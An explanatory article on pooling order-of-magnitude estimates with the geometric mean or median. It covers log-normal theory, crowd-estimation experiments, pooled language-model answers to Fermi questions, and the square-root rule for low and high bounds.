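# Combining order-of-magnitude estimates with the geometric mean or the median

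## How averaging logarithms works and what it assumes

An order-of-magnitude estimate is accurate to within about a factor of ten. People make such estimates for quantities they cannot measure directly, such as the number of planets in the galaxy that could support life, the cost of an untried project, or the time until a technology arrives. Estimates of the same quantity often differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, and anyone who needs a single number has to combine them. The ordinary average works badly here because the largest one or two estimates almost entirely determine it. People commonly average the logarithms of the estimates instead, which gives the geometric mean, or take the median.

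Suppose five people answer 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 100,000. The arithmetic mean, the sum of the estimates divided by their number, is 20,880. Four of the five answers are far below the mean, and the 100,000 alone contributes 20,000 of it.

The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n positive estimates:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the same thing is easier to compute as

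log G = (log x₁ + log x₂ + … + log xₙ) / n

The base-10 logarithms of the five answers are 2, 2.48, 3, 3.48 and 5, where one unit is one order of magnitude. Their average is 3.19, and 10 to the power 3.19 is about 1,550. Any other base gives the same result.

The median, here 1,000, has as many estimates above it as below it. With an even number of estimates, the convention is to take the arithmetic mean of the middle two, but their geometric mean fits a logarithmic scale better.

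If the fifth person had answered a million, the arithmetic mean would have been 200,880. The geometric mean would have risen by a factor of 10^(1/5), or 1.58, to about 2,460, and the median would not have changed.

The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean hardly matters when the estimates are close together. The forum post *Making better estimates with scarce information* puts the threshold at a ratio of about three between the estimates. Its example of 40 and 50 miles per gallon has an arithmetic mean of 45 and a geometric mean of 44.72. For 1 and 10 planets per star, the means are 5.5 and 3.16.

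### The log-normal distribution

The standard model for quantities of this kind is the log-normal distribution, in which values are positive and their logarithms follow a normal distribution. It arises when a quantity is the product of many independent factors, because the logarithms of the factors add up and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. Its two parameters are the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the quantity's natural logarithm.

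The median and the geometric mean of the distribution are both exp(μ), because the bell curve of the logarithms is symmetric. The arithmetic mean is exp(μ + σ²/2). The ratio of the arithmetic mean to the median is therefore exp(σ²/2), which depends only on the spread and grows very fast with σ, because σ is squared in the exponent. Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018) use the formulas for the arithmetic mean and the median in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, a study of people guessing the number of objects in a jar.

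| σ | About two-thirds of values lie within this factor of the median | Arithmetic mean ÷ median | Share of values below the arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.13 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.65 | 69% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 84% |
| 2.30 (one order of magnitude) | 10 | 14.2 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 | 90 | 93% |
| 4.61 (two orders of magnitude) | 100 | about 40,000 | 99% |

The five answers above have a standard deviation of roughly one order of magnitude, and their arithmetic mean is 13.5 times their geometric mean, close to the ratio in the fourth row. When the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, the arithmetic mean is hardly a typical value, though it is still the expected value of the distribution.

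### Which error each average minimises

One way to choose is to decide what kind of error to avoid. We can then treat the five estimates as equally likely values of the truth, y, and find the answer, z, with the smallest average error.

If the penalty is the squared error, (z − y)², the best answer is the arithmetic mean. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025) prove this in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* by showing that the expected penalty of any answer z exceeds that of the mean m by exactly (z − m)². According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), Savage proved in 1971 that, among penalties that depend only on the gap z − y, squared error is essentially the only one for which the mean is the best answer.

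If the penalty is the absolute error, |z − y|, the best answer is the median. Raising z slightly increases the error for each value below it and reduces the error by the same amount for each value above it, so the total error is smallest when equal numbers of values lie on either side. If the penalty is the squared error of the logarithms, (log z − log y)², the proof for the arithmetic mean applies with logarithms in place of the raw values. The best log z is the average of the log y values, so z is their geometric mean.

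The five estimates bear this out:

| Answer | Average absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Root-mean-square error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (median) | 20,520 | 44,286 | 1.05 |
| 1,552 (geometric mean) | 20,630 | 44,041 | 1.03 |
| 20,880 (arithmetic mean) | 31,648 | 39,573 | 1.53 |

The squared-error column measures misses in raw units, so it can penalise a smaller proportional error more heavily. An answer of 20,880 is wrong by a factor of 209 if the truth is 100 and by a factor of 4.8 if the truth is 100,000, yet squared error penalises the second miss more than 14 times as heavily. That seems the wrong way round for someone who wants to know roughly how big a thing is. But if a person's losses rise in proportion to the quantity, raw units matter and the decision needs an expected value.

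### Normal and Laplace errors

A separate argument starts from how the estimates came about. Suppose each person's estimate is the true value T multiplied by a random error, so that log x = log T + ε. If ε follows a normal curve centred on zero, the probability of seeing the whole set of estimates is proportional to

exp(−Σ(log xᵢ − log T)² / 2σ²)

The geometric mean minimises the sum of squares, so it is the value of T that makes the observed estimates most probable. It is therefore the best estimator in the maximum-likelihood sense.

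If ε instead follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, its density is proportional to exp(−|ε|/b), where b sets the width. The most likely T is then the median of the estimates, because the median minimises the sum of absolute distances on the logarithmic scale. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, prefer the median because the logarithms of people's guesses in such experiments lie closer to a Laplace curve than to a normal one.

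Dijkstra (2011), in *On the extraction of weights from pairwise comparison matrices*, offers a reason to use the normal and Laplace distributions for the logarithms of errors in judging ratios. If overshooting by some factor is as likely as undershooting by it, these logarithms are symmetric around zero. Dijkstra then picks the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions, which is the one with maximum entropy. This is the normal distribution if the logarithms are assumed to have a finite variance, and the Laplace distribution if they are assumed only to have a finite average size.

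Choosing the wrong one of the geometric mean and the median does not reduce precision very much. In large samples with normal log-errors, the median needs about 57% more estimates to match the precision of the geometric mean. With Laplace log-errors, the geometric mean needs twice as many estimates as the median for the same precision.

The more important assumption, which both versions share, is that errors multiply the true value and that the logarithms of the estimates centre on the logarithm of that value. When ten people measure a table with a tape, their errors instead add or subtract a few millimetres. If such errors follow a normal curve, the arithmetic mean is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Additive errors of this kind are hard to believe for guesses spread over several orders of magnitude, because an error large enough to turn 1,000 into 100,000 would, in the other direction,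 turn it into a negative number.

### Inversion and ratios

Another problem with the arithmetic mean is that its result depends on whether the estimates are written as a ratio or as its reciprocal. For example, two cost estimates of 1 and 100 dollars per unit have a mean of 50.5 dollars per unit. Written as units per dollar, the same estimates are 1 and 0.01, and their mean of 0.505 implies a cost of 1.98 dollars per unit, which is lower by a factor of about 25. The geometric mean gives 10 dollars per unit and 0.1 units per dollar, which agree. The median of an odd number of estimates is also consistent, because taking reciprocals reverses their order and leaves the same estimate in the middle.

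In the 1980s, computer engineers argued over how to summarize a machine's speed across several programs in one number. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) gives an example in which computer 1 runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, and computer 2 runs them in 10 and 100. Relative to computer 1, computer 2 takes 10 times as long on one program and a tenth as long on the other. The arithmetic mean of those ratios is 5.05, so computer 1 looks about five times faster. With computer 2 as the reference, the mean is also 5.05, but computer 2 looks faster. The textbook chapter *Choosing the Right Mean* concludes that the geometric mean should be used for such ratios, which makes the two machines equal in this example.

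Smith disagreed that the two computers were equal, since computer 1 needs 1,001 seconds for the whole job and computer 2 needs 110. Smith wrote that the geometric mean is consistent whichever machine serves as the reference, "but it is consistently wrong", and proposed adding up each machine's times before comparing them. The objection is sound when the numbers are parts of a total, but it has less force when they are rival guesses at one unknown quantity, because the sum of those guesses doesn't measure anything useful.

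For combining judgements about ratios there is a theorem. Aczél and Saaty proved it in 1983 for the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method in which each judge states how many times more important one item is than another. Saaty and Özdemir (2014), in *How Many Judges Should There Be in a Group*, set out the conditions on the rule f that combines n judgements:

- Separability: the rule passes each judgement through the same function g and joins the results with an operation that is continuous, associative and cancellative. Cancellative means that changing one input always changes the output.
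- Unanimity: if every judge answers x, the combined answer is x.
- Homogeneity: if every judge's ratio becomes u times as large, so does the combined ratio.
- The reciprocal property: combining the inverted judgements gives the inverse of the combined judgement, f(1/x₁, …, 1/xₙ) = 1/f(x₁, …, xₙ).

The only rules that satisfy separability, unanimity and homogeneity are the geometric mean and the root-mean-powers, which raise each judgement to a power γ, average the results, and take the γth root. The arithmetic mean is the case γ = 1. Requiring the reciprocal property as well, even for just one set of judgements that are not all equal, leaves only the geometric mean. Aczél and Alsina later extended the result to judges of unequal standing, for whom the rule is the weighted geometric mean, x₁^q₁ × … × xₙ^qₙ, with weights that sum to 1. For example, estimates of 100 and 10,000 with weights of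 three-quarters and one-quarter combine to 316.

The theorem rules out the arithmetic mean for anyone who cares about inversion, but it is a much weaker argument against the median. With an odd number of judges, the median satisfies unanimity, homogeneity and the reciprocal property. It fails only separability, because moving an outlier further out doesn't change the median, which many people would consider an advantage. The conditions also don't refer to a true value, so a method that meets them is coherent but not necessarily accurate.

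Dijkstra derives the weighted geometric mean differently, by requiring that combined ratios multiply together properly when each expert's own ratios do. This requirement is directly relevant to Fermi estimates, which are rough figures built by multiplying a few guessed factors. Suppose one person guesses that a country has 10 factories with 20 workers each, and another guesses 1,000 factories with 500 workers each. Averaging the factors geometrically gives 100 factories with 100 workers each, or 10,000 workers in all. Averaging the two totals, 200 and 500,000, geometrically also gives 10,000. With arithmetic means, the factors give 131,300 workers and the totals give 250,100.

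### Zeros, tiny values and shared bias

Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so a geometric mean can't include negative estimates, such as a forecast loss. A single zero makes the product, and therefore the geometric mean, zero. Adding a small constant to every estimate makes it possible to take logarithms when some estimates are zero, but the result then depends heavily on the constant. For estimates of 0, 1,000 and 1,000, adding 1 and subtracting it again at the end gives 99, while doing the same with 0.001 gives 10.

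Very small estimates cause a milder form of the same problem. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, compare pairs of numbers that all have an arithmetic mean of 5. The geometric mean of 1 and 9 is 3, that of 0.1 and 9.9 is 0.995, and that of 0.01 and 9.99 is 0.316. They also describe three judges comparing two options. Two prefer the second option by 2 to 1, the third prefers the first by 99 to 1, and the geometric mean is 2.9 to 1 for the first. In the set of five, changing the lowest answer from 100 to 0.01 lowers the geometric mean from about 1,550 to 246, but lowers the arithmetic mean only from 20,880 to 20,860.

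The median resists extreme values at both ends and stays within the range of the sound estimates as long as these are a majority. But it discards most of the information about how large the estimates are. It also helps little when there are very few estimates, because the median of three is one person's answer, and with two there is no middle estimate.

None of these averages removes a shared bias, an error in the same direction across most estimates. Suppose each guess equals the truth T times a shared factor b times a personal error. The average logarithm of the guesses is then log T + log b + the average logarithm of the personal errors. The last term shrinks as more people answer, but log b does not. With personal errors of one order of magnitude, the last term typically puts the geometric mean of 100 guesses off by a factor of about 1.26. Jayles and colleagues found that when people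 guess large quantities, the median of the logarithms of their guesses is about 0.9 times the logarithm of the truth. For a true value of one million, that puts the median guess near 250,000, too low by a factor of four. With a larger crowd that shared this bias, the median would only vary less around 250,000. Correcting the bias takes outside evidence, such as how similar people did on questions with known answers.

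## Pooling many guesses from people and language models

In a February 1907 letter to *Nature*, "One Vote, One Value", the statistician Francis Galton considered how juries should assess damages and how committees should decide how much money to grant. He wanted each member's proposed sum to have the same influence on the result. With the arithmetic mean, members gain influence by naming more extreme sums. Galton wrote that it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", as quoted by his biographer Karl Pearson in *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. Galton proposed the median instead, because a majority would reject any other sum as too high or too low.

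That argument is about fairness, and it would hold even if the median were usually wrong. A week later, Galton (1907) examined the median's accuracy in *Vox Populi*. Visitors to a cattle show in Plymouth had paid sixpence each to guess the weight of an ox after it was slaughtered and dressed. Galton borrowed the cards, 787 of which were legible. He reported a median of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found that the median was actually 1,208 lb and the weight 1,197 lb. The median was therefore 11 lb, or 0.9%, too high.

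Two weeks after the article, a reader, R. H. Hooker, wrote to *Nature* that the arithmetic mean seemed to have done better than the median, and estimated the mean from Galton's summary table at 1,196 lb. Galton (1907) replied in *Ballot Box* that the mean of all the guesses was 1,197 lb, which is exactly the ox's weight after Wallis's correction. Galton declined to debate the general merits of the mean and the median, but added that removing one guess shifts the median by only half a place in the ranking, but can move the mean of a small set a lot.

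The arithmetic mean was the most accurate average in the most famous example of a wise crowd, but that example is a poor guide to order-of-magnitude estimates because its guesses were skewed in the opposite direction. A quarter of them were more than 46 lb below the median, while the top quarter began only 28 lb above it. The long lower tail pulled the mean below the median of 1,208 lb to 1,197 lb, which happened to be the true weight. The guesses were also very close together, with a standard deviation of about 62 lb, or 5% of the weight. This puts the geometric mean at roughly 1,195 lb, only 2 lb from the arithmetic mean. Another correspondent, F. H. Perry-Coste, objected that most people who enter such competitions are butchers and farmers who judge cattle for a living. Galton doubted that so many entrants could all be experts, but he had no record of their occupations. Expert or not,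 few of them can have been unsure of the order of magnitude.

### Guesses with a long upper tail

The students in an experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, often were unsure of it. The researchers asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography, migration and crime. They chose questions to which students were unlikely to know the answer but about which they would have some idea, and paid for answers within 40% of the truth. Each student first answered alone. The averages of these first answers, with their deviations from the truth, were:

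| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 (+1,337%) | 132 (−28%) | 130 (−29%) |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border, km | 734 | 1,959 (+167%) | 338 (−54%) | 300 (−59%) |
| Zurich's gain in inhabitants, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 (+166%) | 8,178 (−19%) | 10,000 (−1%) |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 (+323%) | 174 (−12%) | 170 (−14%) |
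| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 (+59%) | 285 (−55%) | 250 (−61%) |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 (+1,357%) | 6,039 (−35%) | 4,000 (−57%) |

An individual's first answer was usually closer to the truth than the arithmetic mean, which was closer in only 21.3% of cases. When Lorenz and colleagues took logarithms, the mean of the logarithms was closer to the logarithm of the truth than the individual's answer in 77.1% of cases. The two percentages use different scales, but the geometric mean is also closer to the truth than the arithmetic mean on all six questions in raw units. On the question about rapes the margin is narrow, and the geometric mean has the larger proportional error, being too low by a factor of 2.2 while the arithmetic mean is too high by a factor of 1.6. The geometric mean is also closer than the median on five of the six questions.

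All six geometric means are too low, by factors of 1.1 to 2.2. If the logarithms of the guesses were centred on the truth and the questions were independent, all six would fall on the same side only about one time in 32. Averaging logarithms removed most of the error caused by very high guesses, which had masked a tendency to guess low.

The researchers also had to remove some answers. One student's were a thousand times larger than anyone else's, apparently because the student confused metres with kilometres, and a few others entered absurd numbers for fun. Removing these answers favours the arithmetic mean, because very large values affect it more than the geometric mean. In a set of 144 answers, making one of them a thousand times larger raises the geometric mean by about 5%, but raises the arithmetic mean by about seven times the size of the original answer.

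Each student then answered every question four more times. Between rounds, they saw the group's arithmetic mean on some questions, all twelve of the group's answers on others, and neither on the rest. Seeing other people's answers made the guesses converge strongly without making the group's geometric mean much more accurate. The slight improvement came mainly when students saw the arithmetic mean, which was too high and so raised the guesses of a crowd that had guessed too low. It is therefore better to collect estimates before people see each other's answers, because the narrower spread afterwards makes the estimates look more reliable than they are.

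### Correcting a predictable bias

If crowds guess low in a regular way, it should be possible to measure the bias and undo it. Kao and colleagues tried this with 812 people, each of whom guessed the number of objects in one of five jars, which held from 54 to 27,852 objects. The guesses for each jar roughly followed a log-normal distribution. Its two parameters rose in straight lines with the natural logarithm of the true number J:

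μ = 0.87 ln J + 0.68

σ = 0.16 ln J − 0.30

For the jar with 659 objects, ln J is 6.49, so μ is 6.33 and σ is 0.74. The expected median is exp(6.33), or about 559, which is 15% too low. The expected arithmetic mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), or about 735, which is 12% too high. For the largest jar, which holds 27,852 objects, the same lines give a median of about 14,500 and a mean of about 35,600. As the number of objects grows, the typical guess falls further below the truth, but the guesses also spread out more, and the longer tail of high guesses pulls the mean above the truth.

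The arithmetic mean looks somewhat better for both jars on these fitted lines, but a real crowd's mean is less steady. With the spread expected for the largest jar, the mean guess of the 54 people who saw it has a standard error of about 30%, compared with about 23% for the median. In the actual data, the mean was too high for four of the five jars, the median was too low for four of the five, and neither was consistently more accurate. The arithmetic mean did better here than in the Zurich experiment, probably because people can see a jar and their guesses vary less.

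Kao and colleagues then used the lines to correct the averages. To correct the median M, they solved the first line for J:

J = exp((ln M − 0.68) / 0.87)

A median guess of 1,000, for example, becomes 1,285. A second method corrects the arithmetic mean by putting both lines into the formula exp(μ + σ²/2) and solving for J in the same way. A third method uses all the guesses. It uses the lines to predict the log-normal distribution of guesses for each candidate value of J, then picks the value that makes the observed guesses most probable.

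In simulations, each of the three methods had a smaller error than each of five standard averages, including the geometric mean, in 58% to 78% of trials. The simulations drew guesses from the fitted distributions, which gives the corrections an advantage. When the researchers drew from the real guesses instead, the gains were weaker, and the corrected mean beat only three of the five standard averages.

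The corrections also need training data, which are guesses at quantities with known answers. In the simulations, the third method overtook the median and the geometric mean after about 20 training guesses and all five standard averages after about 80. The corrected mean needed 105 and the corrected median 175. With real guesses, all three needed about 200. Collecting that many is practical for an organisation that asks the same kind of question repeatedly, but hardly for someone with five guesses about a new question.

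With very small crowds, the best average can depend on how large an error is acceptable. Kao and colleagues simulated groups of four people guessing at about 22,000 objects. Of the eight measures, the geometric mean was the least likely to come within 40% of the truth but the most likely to come within 75%. Part of the reason is that a low guess can be wrong by at most 100%, while a high guess can be wrong by any amount, so a generous limit on percentage error favours an average that tends to be low.

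Jayles and colleagues found a similar regularity over a wider range of subjects. The logarithm of the median guess was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value. This factor was 0.91 on 98 older questions, 0.88 on 18 questions repeated from that set, and 0.91 on 18 new ones. The result on new questions is the most useful because it suggests that a correction learned from one set of questions can work on another. To correct a median guess, the researchers divided its logarithm by 0.9. They then showed participants other people's guesses from around this corrected value. As a group, the participants improved their answers more than when they saw guesses from around the median or guesses chosen at random.

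The logarithms of the guesses in these experiments usually had a Laplace shape, which favours the median. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found the same shape in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, where another 216 people answered 42 questions about quantities ranging from the marbles in a jar to the stars in the Milky Way. However, correcting for bias can easily matter more than choosing between the median and the geometric mean.

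When experts forecast familiar quantities, even the choice between the median and the arithmetic mean hardly matters. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) compares the two in 15,455 contests from a long-running survey of American economists, with an average of 35 forecasters per contest. The median was closer to the eventual figure in 50.4% of contests. Its average error was 19%, against 20% for the mean and about 22% for a forecaster picked at random. Professional forecasts of next quarter's output or unemployment rarely differ by large factors, so the median's resistance to outliers makes little difference.

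### Repeated answers from language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give a different answer each time it receives the same question. This makes it easy to collect many guesses from one model. *Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025) compares the median with the arithmetic mean of 30 answers per question from each of ten models. These models, which include GPT-3.5, an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and several LLaMA 2 models, are now old, and none has training data from after April 2024.

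One set of 15 questions asked how many marbles, sweets or coins fit in a small container. The researchers also put these questions to 230 people. For each question, they kept only the answers from people who knew both objects well, about 65 on average. They measured error as the distance from the truth divided by the truth. Combining the human guesses with the median gave an average error of 0.57, compared with 0.91 for the mean.

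The median also did better for all ten models, often by a wide margin. The errors, with the median's first, were 1.00 and 1.29 for GPT-4, 0.49 and 3.12 for the larger LLaMA 3.1 model, and 0.64 and 1,588 for GPT-3.5. A few absurd answers produced the largest gaps. One model gave 30 different answers for the number of marbles in a measuring cup that held 62, ranging from 0 to 73,384 with a median of 81. The zero would also have made the geometric mean zero, so the median is the safer choice for raw output of this kind.

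The advantage disappeared when the models were less likely to make large errors. Chuang and colleagues also asked them for Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote in each state, and gave them the state's results since 1976. To two decimal places, the mean and median had the same error for five of the ten models, the mean had a smaller error for three, and the median had a smaller error for two. Vote shares don't range over orders of magnitude, and the past results gave the models a good starting point.

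Newer models give fewer wild answers, but the upper tail can still matter. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) asked three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) for five Fermi estimates and three business forecasts based on past figures with the company's name withheld. They pooled ten answers from each model to each question, judged the pool by its arithmetic mean, and reported the medians without their errors. The last column below is calculated from those medians and the true values and does not appear in the paper.

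| Question | True value | Error of the arithmetic mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income worldwide | $11,428 | 13.0% | 14.6% |
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway | $450 billion | 72.1% | 11.1% |
| Restaurant spending per person | $2,796 | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Petrol a car uses in its lifetime | 19,200 litres | 41.7% | 17.2% |
| Units of blood donated per day | 40,700 | 15.8% | 1.7% |
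| Share price of a digital services company | $162.88 | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Share price of an online retailer | $184.63 | 15.0% | 20.1% |
| Subscribers to a streaming service | 158.6 million | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The median did better on four of the five Fermi questions, and the mean did better on both share prices. On the subway question, the median was $500 billion, while a few very high answers raised the mean to about $775 billion. The mean was also above the median for both share prices, but the models had guessed low on those, so the mean was closer to the truth. Eight questions are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the experiments with people, where the median has the largest advantage when the answers have a long tail and the middle answers are about right.

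The subway question also shows that the better method can change when each model contributes one summary figure. In separate runs of 30 answers each, the median was $900 billion for GPT-5, $1.05 trillion for Gemini and $278 billion for Claude. The median of these three figures is GPT-5's, which is twice the true cost. Their arithmetic mean is $743 billion, and their geometric mean is $640 billion, or 42% too high. With only three inputs, the geometric mean is closer than the median here because it uses Claude's low figure as well as the two high ones.

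### How much pooling helps a language model

These comparisons don't show whether many answers from one model are much better than one. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 2.51 million answers from 15 freely downloadable models to 529 Fermi questions. They took the geometric mean of answers from 2 to 30 copies of the same model and measured errors in orders of magnitude.

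Their analysis splits the error of each answer into three parts: the model's overall bias μ, the additional error that it typically makes on that particular question, and the random deviation of the single answer. Let A be the variance of the second part across questions, and B the average variance of the third part. The expected squared error of a pool of N answers is then

μ² + A + B/N

Only the last term shrinks as N grows. For the typical model, A made up about 91% of A + B, so almost all the variation came from errors that every copy of the model repeated. Thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Compared with using a single answer, pooling thirty reduced the average error by a median of 1.7% across models, and by at most 5.4%. If the answers to each question had been scattered around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Using the median instead doesn't help,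 because the copies share a bias on each question.

Chuang and colleagues saw much larger gains over single answers with some weak models. This is plausible given that those models occasionally give extreme answers, such as 73,384 to a question about a measuring cup. Fortuna and Bertalanič used a setting with less randomness, but increasing the randomness changed a team's error by at most about 1%. They also capped each answer's error at five orders of magnitude, so a few extreme answers could not dominate the results.

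All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the typical crossover at about two million. This resembles the bias that Kao and colleagues corrected in people, but the same correction helped the models much less. The straight-line trend explained a median of only 17% of the variance A. Correcting for it using questions with known answers removed the overall bias but barely changed the errors on individual questions. How far a crowd undershoots depends largely on the jar's contents, but a model's error on a Fermi question comes mostly from the information it has about the subject.

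Letting the models share answers didn't help either. After two rounds in which each copy received the others' answers and revised its own, disagreement within teams had fallen by 93%, but the errors on individual questions had hardly changed. Sharing answers had much the same effect on the Zurich students.

Combining different models helped a little more. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of the same models, but none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than the best team of copies of a single model. Different models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. All 15 models were fairly small, at 3 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models might share fewer errors. On the subway question, Claude guessed low where GPT-5 and Gemini guessed high, and averaging can cancel errors in opposite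 directions.

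## Turning a low and a high bound into one figure

People who can't guess a quantity directly can often still name one figure that is surely too low and another that is surely too high. The usual rule for turning these bounds into a single Fermi estimate is to multiply them and take the square root, which gives their geometric mean:

estimate = √(low × high)

OpenStax's *Estimates and Fermi Calculations*, a section of a physics textbook, applies the rule to the mass of a moose. A moose must weigh more than a person (about 100 kg) and less than a car (about 1,000 kg). The square root of 100 × 1,000 is 316, so the estimate is 300 kg to one significant figure.

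*Guesstimation*, by Weinstein and Adam (2009), asks how many circus clowns can fit into a Volkswagen Beetle. The answer must be more than one and less than 100. The arithmetic mean of these bounds is about 50, which is 50 times the lower bound but only half the upper one. The geometric mean, 10, is a factor of ten from both. If the true number lies between the bounds, an answer of 10 is wrong by at most a factor of ten. In general, the geometric mean is wrong by at most a factor of √(high/low), and any other figure could be wrong by more.

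### The mental shortcut

Few people can take square roots in their heads, so Weinstein and Adam use an approximation. They write each bound as a coefficient between 1 and 10 times a power of ten, then average the coefficients and average the exponents. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Fermi Estimates*, does this to estimate how many minutes of television the average 15-year-old watches per day. The bounds are 2 and 400 minutes, or 2 × 10⁰ and 4 × 10². The coefficients average 3 and the exponents average 1, which gives 3 × 10¹, or 30 minutes. The exact geometric mean is 28.28.

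If the exponents add up to an odd number, their average ends in a half. The remedy is to round the average down and multiply the estimate by 3, because the dropped half power of ten is √10, or about 3.16. For bounds of 20 and 400, the coefficients average 3 and the exponents average 1.5, so the estimate is 3 × 3 × 10¹, or 90. The actual geometric mean is 89.44.

The Aperiodical's *Approaching Fermi problems with the approximate geometric mean* explains why the shortcut works. For bounds a × 10^x and b × 10^y, the geometric mean is √(ab) × 10^((x+y)/2), and the shortcut replaces √(ab) with (a + b)/2. The result never falls below the geometric mean. For whole-number coefficients, it is furthest above when they are 1 and 9, because the shortcut uses 5 instead of 3. Bounds of 1 and 900 therefore give 50 instead of 30.

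The Aperiodical treats this as a minor error because a difference of 20 is small next to an upper bound of 900. But the ratio matters more in an order-of-magnitude estimate, and 50 is too high by two-thirds. That is tolerable in a single figure, but multiplying four factors that each have this error would give a result almost eight times too high.

Multiplying by 3 is also safer than rewriting one bound so that the exponents differ by an even number. For bounds of 1 and 1,000, writing 1,000 as 10 × 10² gives 55, while multiplying by 3 gives 30. The exact geometric mean is 31.6.

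### Estimates with several factors

Most Fermi estimates multiply several factors. The square-root rule suits them because multiplying the factors' geometric means gives the same result as multiplying all the low bounds and all the high bounds, then taking the geometric mean of the two products, as in the earlier example of factories and workers.

Not every factor needs bounds. To estimate the mass of the oceans, OpenStax bounds only their average depth, between 1 and 10 km, and uses 3 km. Multiplying this depth by the Earth's surface area and the density of water gives 9 × 10²⁰ kg, compared with a published figure of 1.4 × 10²¹ kg.

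Errors also partly cancel in a product. On a logarithmic scale the errors of the factors add up, and if they are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances:

s² = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose three quantities are multiplied, and each is typically wrong by a factor of 3, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. The product is then typically wrong by √3 × 0.48 = 0.83 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 6.7. Multiplying the three low bounds and the three high bounds gives a factor of 27 in each direction, but the product is only that far off if all three quantities are at their lowest or highest at once.

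Splitting a quantity into factors is worthwhile only if the estimator knows the factors better than the whole. The blog post *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* (2021) gives a rough test. For the whole quantity and for each factor, the estimator finds the number of orders of magnitude between the low and high bounds and squares it. Splitting is worthwhile if the squares for the factors add up to less than the square for the whole.

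The post's example is the population of Chile. Direct bounds of 1 million and 100 million people give an estimate of 10 million. They are two orders of magnitude apart, so the square is 4. The alternative is to multiply the number of regions by the average number of people in each:

| Quantity | Low bound | High bound | Geometric mean | Squared range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, guessed directly | 1 million | 100 million | 10 million | 4 |
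| Number of regions | 5 | 30 | 12.2 | 0.6 |
| People per region | 500,000 | 5 million | 1.58 million | 1 |
| Regions × people per region | | | 19.4 million | 1.6 |

The sum of 1.6 is well below 4, so splitting is the better choice by this test. The result is also much closer to the true population, about 18 million according to the post. It is even closer than the geometric mean of five people's direct guesses, 21 million.

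Luck contributed to this, because two errors nearly cancelled. Chile has 16 regions, so the estimate of 12.2 was too low by a factor of 1.3, while the estimate of people per region was too high by a factor of 1.4. The test also assumes that all the bounds are equally cautious. The direct bounds were figures that seemed "much too low" and "much too high", but the bounds for the factors were only lower and upper guesses. Someone who is overconfident about the factors will set narrow bounds for them and pass the test without knowing any more.

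Better evidence comes from experiments. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed two earlier studies with questions such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. Splitting the question into factors improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six other problems. The paper's new experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates, also showed an improvement for extreme and uncertain values. Someone who already has a fair idea of the answer therefore gains little by splitting up the question.

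The sum of squares fails if the errors are correlated, and *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* describes multiplication as especially sensitive to correlated errors. If all three factors in the earlier example are 3 times too high, the product is 27 times too high.

One bad factor can also ruin a product. Muehlhauser tried to estimate annual new car sales in the United States by multiplying five numbers:

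- 15 cars sold per dealership per month
- 12 months
- 7.5 dealerships per town of at least 10,000 people
- 300 such towns per county
- 2,500 counties

The result was just over a billion cars, but the actual figure in 2009 was about 5.5 million. A reader traced the error to the number of towns per county, which Muehlhauser had bounded between 10 and 5,000. His estimate of 300 implied 750,000 towns and at least 7.5 billion Americans. The reader thought that one such town per county was about right, which lowers the result to 3.4 million cars. The square-root rule couldn't have corrected the estimate of towns per county, because the true value was below the lower bound. Checking what the intermediate figures implied would have revealed the error.

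### How the bounds affect the answer

Even when the truth lies between the bounds, the estimate depends heavily on their values. Making the lower bound ten times smaller reduces the estimate by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If a cautious person had set the moose's lower bound at 10 kg instead of 100 kg, the estimate would have fallen from 316 to 100 kg, while the arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 550 to 505 kg. The square-root rule gives both bounds equal influence, so the lower one deserves as much thought as the upper.

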